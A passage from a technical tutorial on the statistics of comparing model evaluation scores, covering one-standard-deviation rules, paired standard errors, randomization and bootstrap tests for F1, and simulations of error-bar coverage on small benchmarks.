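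The rule is more useful for choosing which candidates to test again. Two equally good models will differ by more than one standard error in the same direction on two separate sets of questions only about 5% of the time (2 × 0.159²), so a model that passes twice has met the usual 5% standard. If the real gap is one standard error on each test, the better model passes both 25% of the time. A 95% test on all the questions together would detect that gap slightly more often, 29% of the time, but it requires running the second set on every candidate, including those that did badly on the first.

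Another argument for the version based on the standard deviation across runs is that a real gap of that size is useful to someone who will train a model only once. With a real gap of one standard deviation, a single training run of the better method beats a single run of the other about 76% of the time. A significance test with hundreds of runs could detect a gap far too small for that person to notice. But the word "significantly" usually refers to the strength of the evidence for a gap, not to its size.

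### False winners and exaggerated leads

The harm done by a low threshold depends on how many of the tested ideas work. Suppose researchers test 100 new methods, of which 80 are exactly as good as the old one and 20 are better by one standard error of the difference. They announce every method whose score exceeds the old one's by more than the threshold.

| Threshold | Real improvements announced | False ones announced |
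|---|---|---|
| One standard error of the difference | 10 | 13 |
| 95% test | 3 | 2 |

With the one-standard-deviation threshold, researchers detect three times as many real improvements as with the 95% test, but they also report six times as many false ones. More than half of their announcements are wrong, compared with about two in five under the 95% test. If most new ideas worked, a much smaller share would be wrong. The share rises when researchers compare many models and report only the winners.

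This may be acceptable inside a laboratory, because the staff can retest all 23 methods and discard the failures. But once the results are published, another team may build on a false winner without ever retesting it.

Reporting only the leads that pass the threshold also exaggerates their size. If the real gap is 0.042, the measured lead averages 0.042 over all possible tests. But a threshold of 0.042 excludes the lower half of the results, and the remaining leads average 0.075, nearly twice the real gap. Anyone who repeats the comparison should expect a smaller lead than the published one.

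A stricter threshold exaggerates the leads that pass it even more. With the same real gap, the leads that pass a 95% test average 0.104, about two and a half times the true value, because only the luckiest results pass. Publishing only the leads that pass causes this exaggeration at any threshold. Researchers can avoid it by reporting every lead with its standard error.

### "Within one standard deviation" does not mean equal

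A difference below one standard deviation does not show that two models perform equally well, although using that threshold to pick a winner encourages people to treat smaller differences as ties. Model B's lead has a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.122, so B could be about 4 points worse than A or 12 points better. A 200-item test is too small to distinguish these possibilities.

*Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) warns that its standard deviations "do not establish statistical equivalence". Some of them combine 21 results from different datasets and seeds, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. A method could beat another on every dataset and still be within one such standard deviation of it. In the earlier example, Model A scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 on three tests, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A model that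 scored 0.05 higher on all three would count as tied with it.

It is a mistake to treat a comparison of error bars as a formal test. *LACS* (2026), which presents a method for skipping less useful training examples, cautions that reporting a mean with its standard deviation is not a significance test, and neither is checking whether two such ranges overlap.

Bruun and Smart read slightly too much into differences below two sigma when they conclude from them that o3-mini's logical reasoning "appears generalisable" across themes. The 95% interval for the gap between the two Danish themes runs from −0.04 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with a large effect. With 100 puzzles per theme, their test has 80% power only if the real gap is about 19 percentage points or more. The partial-credit scores make a large effect less likely, but the share of puzzles solved doesn't establish that the theme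 is irrelevant.

These ties also lead to contradictions in a ranking. Suppose three models score 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81, each with a standard deviation of 0.025. The top model ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, but the top model beats the third because it is 0.03 ahead. Rudenko and colleagues handle this by working down from the best method. The best method and all those it ties with share rank 1. The first method it beats gets rank 2 and becomes the new reference. In the example, the third model gets rank 2, although it ties with the second model, which has rank 1.

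*MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for programs that generate artificial time series, avoids sharp tiers by starting each method at rank 1, then adding a full place for every method that beats it by more than the noise and half a place for every tie. The three models in the example would get ranks of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The problem was common in the benchmark's main run, where 28.5% of the pairs of methods tied, and another 11.7% did not tie with each other but both tied with some third method.

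Highlighting in tables can hide the same problem. *SparseCoder* (2023), which presents a model for analysing source code, highlights every score within a set multiple of the standard deviation from the best score as a joint winner. This standard deviation is calculated from the scores in the table row, so it measures how much the methods differ, not how much each score would vary if someone repeated the measurement. If the row contains 0.84, 0.80 and 0.78, the standard deviation is 0.031. Adding a poor method that scores 0.50 raises it to 0.155, which makes the range for joint winners five times as wide even though the evidence about the other three methods hasn't changed.

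To support a claim that two models perform about equally well, researchers have to decide how large a difference can be and still count as negligible. *Rethinking Diffusion Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that outline objects in images, bases this margin on the standard deviation across ten training runs. It treats two results as similar only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin on either side of zero. If only part of the interval does, the result may be inconclusive. The 90% interval for Model B's lead runs from −0.029 to 0.109. With a margin of 0.03, about one standard error, A and B would not count as similar under this test, and B would not count as better either.

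## Comparing models on the same questions

The interval for Model B's lead assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, but A and B answered the same 200 items. If those items happened to be easier than usual, both F1 scores are too high, and subtracting one from the other removes part of the error. The uncertainty in the lead is therefore usually smaller than the value calculated from the two printed standard errors.

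### The paired standard error

The propagation formula handles this with its covariance term. For a difference, this term is −2 × covariance. The covariance equals r × SE_A × SE_B, where r is the correlation between the two errors. Hence:

**paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)**

With r = 0, this is the formula for independent scores. For Model B's lead of 0.040, the result depends heavily on r:

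| Correlation r | Standard error of the lead | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.026 | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.019 | 2.12 | 0.03 |

The lead becomes significant once r exceeds about 0.76. A table that prints 0.800 ± 0.031 and 0.840 ± 0.028 gives no information about r, so readers cannot tell from the printed error bars whether B is better.

For accuracy, an analyst with the question-level results does not need to estimate r. Each question gets a difference: 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. When the lead is small, the z-score is approximately:

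z ≈ (questions only B gets right − questions only A gets right) / √(questions on which exactly one model is right)

Model B classified eight more items correctly than Model A. If B alone was right on 16 items and A alone on 8, z is 8/√24 = 1.6. If the counts were 34 and 26, the lead would still be eight items, but z would be 8/√60 = 1.0.

### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured the correlation for programs that find grammatical relations, such as the subject of a verb. He compared two programs built on different principles, using ten sets of relations. The correlation between their recall results was −0.05 on one set and between 0.29 and 0.53 on the other nine, with a median of 0.38. When Yeh compared variants of a single program, all 40 correlations were positive, and 37 were at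 least 0.50.

Treating two models' scores as independent overstates the standard error of their difference by 27% when the correlation is 0.38, and by 124% when it is 0.80. The error is therefore largest in the comparison researchers make most often, between a model and a slightly modified version of itself.

Recent language models follow a similar pattern. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Each model's accuracy had a standard error of about 1.15 percentage points, so the formula for independent scores gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two models. The paired standard errors were smaller, between 1.13 and 1.40 points. The smallest was for Yi-6B and its chat version, whose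 results had a correlation of about 0.50, and the largest was for two models from different developers, with a correlation of about 0.26.

In this case, the same five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level with either the paired or the unpaired formula. Among the other ten, the difference closest to significance was a lead of 2.5 points, whose p-value fell from about 0.13 to 0.051 with pairing.

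### Miller's recommendation

Miller recommends the paired standard error whenever two models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new data. Reports that compare models should include the difference for each pair of models, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores. Readers can use the correlation to check the calculation or apply it to a similar pair.

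The fictional models Galleon and Dreadnought show how such a table changes the conclusions:

| Benchmark | Leader | Lead in points | Standard error if independent | Correlation | Paired standard error | Paired z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Galleon | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| HumanEval | Dreadnought | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | Dreadnought | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

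(Miller prints 2.1 for the paired standard error on HumanEval, but the two models' standard errors and the correlation of 0.64 give 2.6. The lead is not significant with either value.)

Galleon's lead on MATH is the only one that chance is unlikely to explain, and pairing lowers its p-value from 0.01 to 0.0004. Dreadnought leads on the other two benchmarks, and by wider margins, so it looks better at first. Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to favor Galleon instead. That conclusion is fair for mathematics in English, but the HumanEval result does not show which model is the better programmer.

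Evaluation software can do this calculation automatically. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a collection of more than 70 benchmarks whose maintainers use both the independent and the paired analysis. The paper reports that the paired intervals are typically narrower because pairing removes the variation in difficulty between questions.

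### Wang's measurements across model pairs

Miller's correlations are invented, and Yeh's come from old systems. Wang measured the paired error directly for current language models in a study that first appeared in December 2025. In this "all-pairs comparison", Wang collected the models' question-level results on each benchmark and calculated the standard error of the difference for every pair of models. The study covers more than 100,000 pairs and millions of individual answers. For some benchmarks, it includes many answers from each model to each question (about 1,000 for the mathematics benchmark MATH500), which makes it possible to separate question noise from answer noise. The plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, because it is clear which of those models is better.

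On most benchmarks, the paired standard error was close to the standard error of one model's own score:

SE of (A − B) ≈ SE of A = √(p(1−p)/n)

The independent formula would make the standard error of the difference 1.41 times as large. In the paired formula, Wang's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

Wang explains the pattern with a model of question difficulty. Suppose two equally good models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, but answer independently. The variance of each answer is u(1−u), so the variance of the difference is 2u(1−u). If u were the same for every question, this would be 2p(1−p), as in the independent formula. In practice, a model almost always gets some questions right and almost always gets others wrong, and these questions add little variance. Wang describes how u varies across questions with a beta distribution, which covers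 values between 0 and 1. With parameters p and 1−p, the average of 2u(1−u) is exactly p(1−p), the variance of one model's score.

The practical effect is largest on small benchmarks. Wang calculates how large a lead has to be on HumanEval's 164 problems to reach a p-value of 0.05, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
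| Independent | 6 points | 11 points |
| Independent, with answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

"Averaged" means that each model answers every problem many times and the analyst uses its average score on each problem.

The rule of thumb has exceptions. When models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, their answers are mostly unrelated guesses, so the independent formula is more accurate. Two results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, were outliers because one system had reused another's outputs and applied a fixed filter to them. Wang studied only scores based on correct answers, so did not test the rule for F1, and did not correct for questions that come in related groups.

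### What pairing does to the one-standard-deviation rule

If the standard error of the difference is about the same as one model's standard error, a lead of one printed standard error has a z-score of about 1, where the independent formula gives 0.71. The table shows how often three versions of the rule declare a winner between two equally good models with equal standard errors:

| Rule for calling one model better | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
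|---|---|---|---|
| Lead exceeds one model's standard error | 48% | 32% | 11% |
| Lead exceeds the standard error of the difference, calculated as if independent | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| One-sigma error bars do not overlap | 16% | 5% | 0.2% |

For a typical pair of language models on a shared benchmark, the loosest version of the one-standard-deviation rule gives a false positive about a third of the time when there is no real difference. Checking whether one-sigma error bars overlap is about as strict as the conventional 5% test. For closely related models, the overlap check is much stricter than that test, and researchers who rely on it will miss many real improvements. The conclusion that the same error bars support therefore depends on which models are being compared.

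### Averaging several answers

Pairing removes the part of the question noise that both models share, but answer noise remains because each model's answers are sampled independently, so the two variances add. Wang found that answer noise is typically larger than question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from question noise was usually less than half that from answer noise.

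This makes repeated answers useful. Wang compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, starting both from the same model. Treating the results as independent showed no clear difference between the methods. The paired z-score was 1.7, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results on each task over five successive saved versions of each model. Question noise was about a sixth of answer noise in this experiment, so 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter.

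The balance between answer noise and question noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and may only turn answer noise into question noise, which averaging cannot remove.

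Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. To detect a given gap with 80% power at the 0.05 level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (question variance + answer variance of both models / answers per question) / gap²

Miller again lets difficulty vary evenly from 0 to 1, this time for two models with a correlation of 0.5. The question variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With no answer noise, detecting a gap of 3 points would take 727 questions. (Miller gets 969 from a variance of 1/9, which appears to be a slip.) With an answer variance of 1/6 for each model, the test would need about 3,600 questions if each model answers each question once, or about 1,000 if each answers ten times.

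Averaging many answers per question can also make a trivial difference significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, on each of which one model has a 60% chance of being right and another has 61%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to detect the one-point gap. With enough answers per question, the gap becomes significant. But if each model answered each question many times and submitted its most frequent answer, both would score 100%. A significant difference in average accuracy may therefore disappear in a system that combines several answers.

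### Testing a difference in F1

With F1 scores based on pooled counts, the analyst cannot average item-by-item differences, because a single item has no F1 of its own. The analyst still needs to know how the two models did on each item. Suppose the results for A and B break down like this:

| | Positive items | Negative items |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 76 | 76 |
| Only B right | 8 | 8 |
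| Only A right | 4 | 4 |
| Both models wrong | 12 | 12 |

Error propagation also gives the covariance between the two models' F1 scores. Each item changes each model's F1 by a small amount. For example, a positive that both models find adds 0.0020 to A's F1 and 0.0016 to B's. Multiplying the two changes for each item and adding up the products gives a covariance of 0.00056, or a correlation of 0.65. The lead then has a standard error of 0.025, a z-score of 1.6 and a p-value of 0.11.

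Yeh describes a test that needs no such formula, the randomization test. It starts from the assumption that the two models are interchangeable, so that any item flagged by only one of them could just as well have been flagged by the other. For A and B, it works as follows:

1. Leave the items that both models flagged, 76 positives and 12 negatives, in both models' results.
2. List the items that only one model flagged. There are 24 of them, 12 positive and 12 negative.
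3. Toss a coin for each of these items to decide which model gets the flag.
4. Calculate both F1 scores and the difference between them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference, in either direction, is at least 0.04.

With 24 items there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible assignments, few enough for a computer to try them all. About 12% give a difference of 0.04 or more, close to the 0.11 from error propagation, so B's lead would not be significant.

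Yeh's example compares two methods for finding modifiers in text, with F1 scores of 47.5% and 35.2%. 86 responses came from just one method or the other, which was too many to try every possible shuffle, so Yeh used 1,048,576 random ones. The first method led by at least the observed margin in 14,794 of them, for a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The independent formula would give about 0.035. The choice of test mattered more for precision, where the second method led by 64.1% to 49.5%. A standard test that assumes independence put the p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, but the randomization test put it below 0.04.

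Random shuffling adds its own error. With 1,000 shuffles, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007, which can decide whether a borderline difference counts as significant. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) presents an algorithm that avoids this error by calculating the exact p-value. Many different shuffles produce the same difference in correct answers, so the algorithm tracks the probability of each possible difference instead of listing every shuffle. In a simulated comparison of two programs on 10,000 sentences, it took about a tenth of a second, while 20,000 random shuffles took ten times as long. The method also works for F1, but it then has to track more than one total.

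An analyst who ignores the covariance loses power to detect a difference. In *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026) simulated two classifiers with true F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720 on 250 items, 100 of them positive. The randomization test detected the difference 85% of the time, compared with 61% for a formula-based test from Takahashi and colleagues with its covariance set to zero.

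The covariance matters even though the two simulated classifiers made unrelated mistakes, because F1 depends on how many positives a test contains and both classifiers were tested on the same ones. Error propagation gives a correlation of about 0.48 between their scores, enough to explain the whole gap in power. Hsu and colleagues also propose a test that did about as well as the randomization test. It assumes that the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, and Hsu and colleagues warn that it may lose power and give inaccurate intervals when one classifier is an improved version of the other.

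### The paired bootstrap

A randomization test gives only a p-value, but the paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the lead. It resamples the test items as the ordinary bootstrap does, and each time computes both models' F1 scores on the same resampled items. The middle 95% of the differences between the two scores form the interval. For A and B, with the results in the table above, it would run from about −0.01 to 0.09.

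Drawing a separate set of items for each model would break the pairing and return the standard error to 0.042, the value for independent scores. This mistake is easy to make with software that bootstraps one score at a time.

*Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* compares models that grade eye disease from images. For macro-F1, it uses the paired bootstrap and counts a difference as supported when the 95% interval excludes zero. For accuracy, it uses McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly.

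Wang shows that the bootstrap, the direct calculation from question-level differences, and a sign test on the disagreements give nearly the same answer when the lead is small compared with the number of disagreements, so the choice between them rarely matters for accuracy.

### Items on which both models agree

For accuracy, an item that both models get right or both get wrong has no effect on the lead. This is not true of F1. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers, here called X and Y, disagree on three items. X flags all three and Y flags none, and only one of the three is positive. Both classifiers flag three of the other items and leave four alone. The ranking depends on where the remaining three positives are:

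| The other three positives are among | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|
| the items both classifiers flagged | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| the items neither classifier flagged | 0.20 | 0 |

Y has one more correct answer than X in both cases, because X's three extra flags add one true positive and two false positives. Those flags make X worse than a classifier that has made only one mistake, but better than one that has found no true positives.

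The researchers checked how often this happens with 3,200 pairs of real classifiers, each tested on 500 items, for tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware. In the held-out data, when only the correct labels of the disputed items were known, either classifier could still have been ahead by at least 0.01 in about 21% of pairs on average. Knowing the total number of positives as well reduced this to about 11%.

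When two classifiers flag equally many items, the disputed items alone determine which has the higher F1, though not by how much. A and B each flagged 100 items, so leaving out the agreed items would not change their ranking. A randomization test or bootstrap must still include the agreed items, because using only the 24 disputed items would give A an F1 of 0.33 and B an F1 of 0.67, increasing B's lead from 0.04 to 0.33.

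### When question-level results are unpublished

All of these tests require each model's result on each question, but many papers report only the totals. Some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, release question-level results, so the benchmark's site is worth checking before using an approximation.

Without them, a reader can try several values of r. Setting r to zero is cautious because negative correlations are rare, so a lead that is significant under the independent formula will almost certainly be more significant with pairing. For language models scored on accuracy, Wang suggests using one model's standard error as the standard error of the difference, which amounts to r = 0.5. Wang also publishes measured noise levels for individual benchmarks, which are better than a general rule. For two versions of the same model, r may be higher, but assuming 0.8 without evidence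 can make an insignificant lead look significant.

With a correlation of r = 0.5, B's lead over A has a p-value of 0.18. The highest correlation their scores allow is 0.89, which would require B to be right on every item that A got right. The p-value would then be 0.005.

For accuracy with one answer per question, the totals alone are sometimes enough to rule out significance. A lead of five questions or fewer is never significant at the 0.05 level under the sign test, however many questions the benchmark has. The evidence for a five-question lead is strongest when the leading model got those five questions right, the other got them wrong, and the two matched on every other question. Even then, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.06, the probability that five coin tosses all land the same way. It rises with each additional pair of questions in which each model alone gets one right. Dreadnought's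 lead of 3.1 points on HumanEval is five problems, so it is not significant under this test.

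## Simulations of when Gaussian error bars fail

The sign test uses exact coin-toss probabilities, but most of the intervals and z-scores for Models A and B assume that a score's error follows a normal distribution. This approximation can be poor on a small test. Researchers can measure how poor by simulation, because they choose the true score themselves.

### How a coverage simulation works

Suppose a model has a true F1 of 0.80 on a population with Model A's proportions: 40% true positives, 10% false positives, 10% false negatives and 40% true negatives. The simulation then goes as follows:

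1. Draw a test of, say, 25 items at random from this population.
2. Calculate F1 and its 95% interval from the 25 items alone.
3. Check whether the interval contains 0.80.
4. Repeat many times. The share of intervals that contain 0.80 is the coverage.

A nominal 95% interval with 90% coverage misses the true value twice as often as it should. The coverage estimated by simulation also has a standard error. If the true coverage is 95%, this standard error is 0.7 percentage points after 1,000 repetitions and 0.02 points after a million.

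### F1 on tests of 25 to 5,000 items

Lam and colleagues ran a million repetitions in each of 18 conditions, which combine six test sizes with three kinds of classifier. One classifier has exactly Model A's proportions. For the other two, 80% of the items are positive and precision is 0.80, but recall is 0.80 for one and 0.20 for the other.

They compared four intervals. The Wald interval is the usual one, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors from error propagation. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities for F*, the share of true positives among the items that are positive or flagged, and converts the result to F1. The other two are versions of the Wilson interval, one applied directly to F1 and one applied to F* and then converted. With Model A's proportions, the coverage was:

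| Items in the test | Wald | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson, direct | Wilson, via F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.5% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 92.5% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 500 | 94.8% | 95.7% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 95.0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The Wald interval's coverage was at least 90.3% in all 18 conditions. For Model A's 200 items, coverage should be between 94.1% and 94.8%, so the interval of 0.739 to 0.861 is only slightly overconfident.

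At 25 items, the Wilson interval via F* contained the true F1 more often than the Wald interval, even though it was narrower on average (0.328 against 0.343). The Wald interval is often in the wrong place. When a test happens to suit a good model, the measured F1 is too high and the standard error calculated from it is too small, so the lower end of the interval doesn't reach down to the true value.

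Takahashi and colleagues again used the same six test sizes and a million datasets per condition, but with three classes. The macro-F1 interval did worst when one class had 80% of the items and the other two had 10% each. Its coverage was 79.0% with 25 items, 86.4% with 50, 91.4% with 100 and 94.4% with 500. A 25-item test has only two or three items from each small class, and those two classes have two thirds of the weight in macro-F1.

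Takahashi and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice, because typical applications have large tests. But a large test can have the same problem if few of its items are positive. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 20 are positive, and a model has Model A's precision and recall. The model gets about 16 true positives, 4 false positives and 4 false negatives. Only these 24 items affect F1, about as many as in a 40-item test with Model A's proportions, so the Wald coverage would be about 91% or 92%. At least half the items are positive in all of Lam and colleagues' conditions, so their results look better than those from many real tests would.

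Anglin simulated percentile bootstrap intervals for F1 with 10% positives. Their coverage rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 items and was often below 95% with 100 to 300. Anglin's remedy was to add one imaginary item per group, which brought the coverage to about 95% in almost every case.

### Intervals that pass 1 or have no width

At 25 items and Model A's proportions, 23% of the Wald intervals extended beyond 1. For example, ten true positives and three mistakes give an F1 of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.075, so the upper end of the interval is 1.016. Extending beyond 1 does not harm the coverage, and an author can cut the interval off at 1.

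A zero-width interval is worse because it almost never contains the true value. At 25 items, 0.4% (0.8²⁵) of the simulated tests produce one because the model makes no mistakes. With a recall of 0.20, 1.3% produce one because the model finds no positives.

For scores near 1, this becomes the main problem. Anglin found that the Wald interval for a true recall or precision of 0.95 had 66% coverage with 20 cases and 40% with 10. Coverage is so low with 10 cases because a model with a true recall of 0.95 finds all ten positives in 60% of tests (0.95¹⁰), and the interval then runs from 1 to 1 and misses the true value. Samples this small are realistic for recall, which uses only the positive items, since a set of 200 texts with 5% positives has just ten.

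### The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, considers every possible true accuracy p. For each one, it asks what standard error the score would have if p were the truth, √(p(1−p)/n), and keeps p if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The Wald interval instead calculates a single standard error from the observed score. With an observed score s and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

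centre = (s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(s(1−s)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly. The interval's centre is (0.9 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.836 and its half-width is 0.137, so it runs from 0.699 to 0.972. The centre is below the observed 0.90 because the formula shifts it towards 0.5, by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

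A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which accuracies are plausible before the test. The simplest prior treats all accuracies between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After k correct answers out of n, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of this distribution at each end.

If the model gets all 20 questions right, the parameters are 21 and 1, and the probability that the true accuracy is below x is x²¹. Setting this to 0.025 gives a lower end of 0.839, and setting it to 0.975 gives an upper end of 0.999.

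| Result | Wald | Wilson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 correct | 0.769 to 1.031 | 0.699 to 0.972 | 0.696 to 0.970 |
| 20 of 20 correct | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.839 to 1.000 | 0.839 to 0.999 |

The last two columns are almost the same, but they mean different things. A reader who accepts the prior can say that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being inside the Bayesian interval. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading confidence intervals, such as the Wilson interval, this way.

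For Model A's F1, the Wilson interval via F* runs from 0.733 to 0.854. The Bayesian version adds one to each of the four counts, draws thousands of plausible sets of proportions, and calculates F1 for each. Its interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.85. With 200 balanced items, the choice of method changes the endpoints by about 0.01 at most.

### Bowyer and colleagues' experiments

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the strongest case against the normal approximation in their position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They argue that benchmarks are getting smaller as they get harder to make. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million, and FrontierMath, a set of about 300 advanced mathematics problems, has categories with fewer than three problems.

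The single-model experiment drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each accuracy, generated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Each of the five runs had 80,000 simulated tests. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Gaussian interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed one and a half times as often as it should. The bootstrap interval also missed too often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage even on the smallest tests.

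This design favours the Bayesian interval because, when the true accuracies come from the same distribution as the prior, its average coverage is 95% by construction, whatever the size of the test. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true accuracies bunched around 0.5, 0.17 or 0.83. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but the problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. Making an interval too wide is safer than making it too narrow, but it reduces statistical power.

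**Grouped questions.** On small simulated tests, error bars from Miller's standard error for questions that share a passage still contained the true value too rarely. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each passage came close to the target coverage. However, the simulation's formula makes answers about the same passage strongly correlated, at about 0.6 on average.

Anglin tested a milder case, with a correlation of about 0.1 and some 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people. An interval that ignored the grouping covered a true value of 0.90 only about 65% of the time. The correct standard error is about twice as large, so the nominal 95% interval was in effect a one-sigma interval. Anglin restored the Wilson interval's coverage by dividing the number of texts by the factor by which grouping inflates the variance, with a further correction for the small number of people. This is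 a fairly simple alternative to the Bayesian model.

**Two models.** The normal interval for the difference between two models also had too little coverage on small benchmarks, both when the models answered different questions and when they answered the same ones. But Bowyer and colleagues drew the two true accuracies independently between 0 and 1, so the simulated models were 33 percentage points apart on average. Real models are usually much closer. In an appendix where both models had the same true accuracy and answered the same questions, the normal paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one. The false positive rate depends on this equal-accuracy case, so the headline results exaggerate the risk of finding a false winner with a 95% test.

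Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations for tests of fewer than 100 items, some using small samples drawn from real benchmark results. The simulations support the Wilson interval for a single accuracy. For two models on the same questions, a simple adjustment by Bonett and Price adds two imaginary questions, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second does. This adjustment had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and controlled false positives better. No version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage for paired right-or-wrong answers, even with 100 items.

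For F1, Bowyer and colleagues drew the four proportions at random, with every combination equally likely. The bootstrap's coverage was consistently too low, while the Bayesian interval's was close to the target. They also consider the delta method unreliable on small tests, which agrees with Lam and colleagues' figures for 25 and 50 items.

### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller bases nearly all of the advice in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* on the central limit theorem, and the simulations support its normal approximation for large tests. At 1,000 items, Wald intervals for F1 had 94.9% coverage in all three of Lam and colleagues' scenarios. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They decline to name a cut-off, arguing that analysts don't need one if they use a method that works at every size.

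For a single accuracy, this argument is strong because the Wilson interval takes one line of code. The Wald interval is reliable only with a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers, however many questions there are. A model with a true accuracy of 99.7% makes about three mistakes on 1,000 questions, and a nominal 95% Wald interval then has a coverage of only about 80%. At 98% accuracy, with about 20 mistakes, the coverage is back to roughly 95%. A nearly solved benchmark may therefore not provide enough wrong answers.

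### What happens to a one-sigma rule

Neither Lam and colleagues nor Bowyer and colleagues tested one-sigma bars. (The lowest level in the Bowyer experiments was 80%.) For accuracy, exact binomial probabilities fill the gap:

| True accuracy | Questions | Bar of one standard error, should cover 68% | Wald interval, should cover 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 61% | 88% |
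| 0.95 | 20 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 32% | 40% |

A small test makes Gaussian error bars only slightly less reliable when the true accuracy is 0.50, but much less reliable when it is 0.95 or, by symmetry, 0.05.

Errors in the normal approximation affect the one-sigma rule more than the 95% test when either is used to pick a winner. Suppose two models, both with a true accuracy of 0.95, take separate tests of 20 questions. The one-sigma rule, which requires a lead larger than the standard error of the difference, declares a winner 52% of the time, while the normal approximation predicts 32%. The 95% test declares a winner only about 1% of the time, below its nominal 5%.

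The cause is again the zero standard error of a perfect score. If one model gets all 20 questions right and the other gets 19, the lead is 0.050 and the standard error of the difference is 0.049, so a lead of one question counts as significant under the one-standard-deviation rule. The result is the same if both models answered the same questions. In that case, the Bonett–Price adjustment changes the lead to 0.045 and its standard error to 0.078, and the lead is no longer significant under the rule.

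### What simulated tests leave out

A simulated test is a random draw of questions from a known population, with a correct answer key and no leaked questions. Real benchmarks may not meet any of these conditions, and a better interval formula does not correct for that. The simulations also hold the model fixed, so they do not measure training noise.

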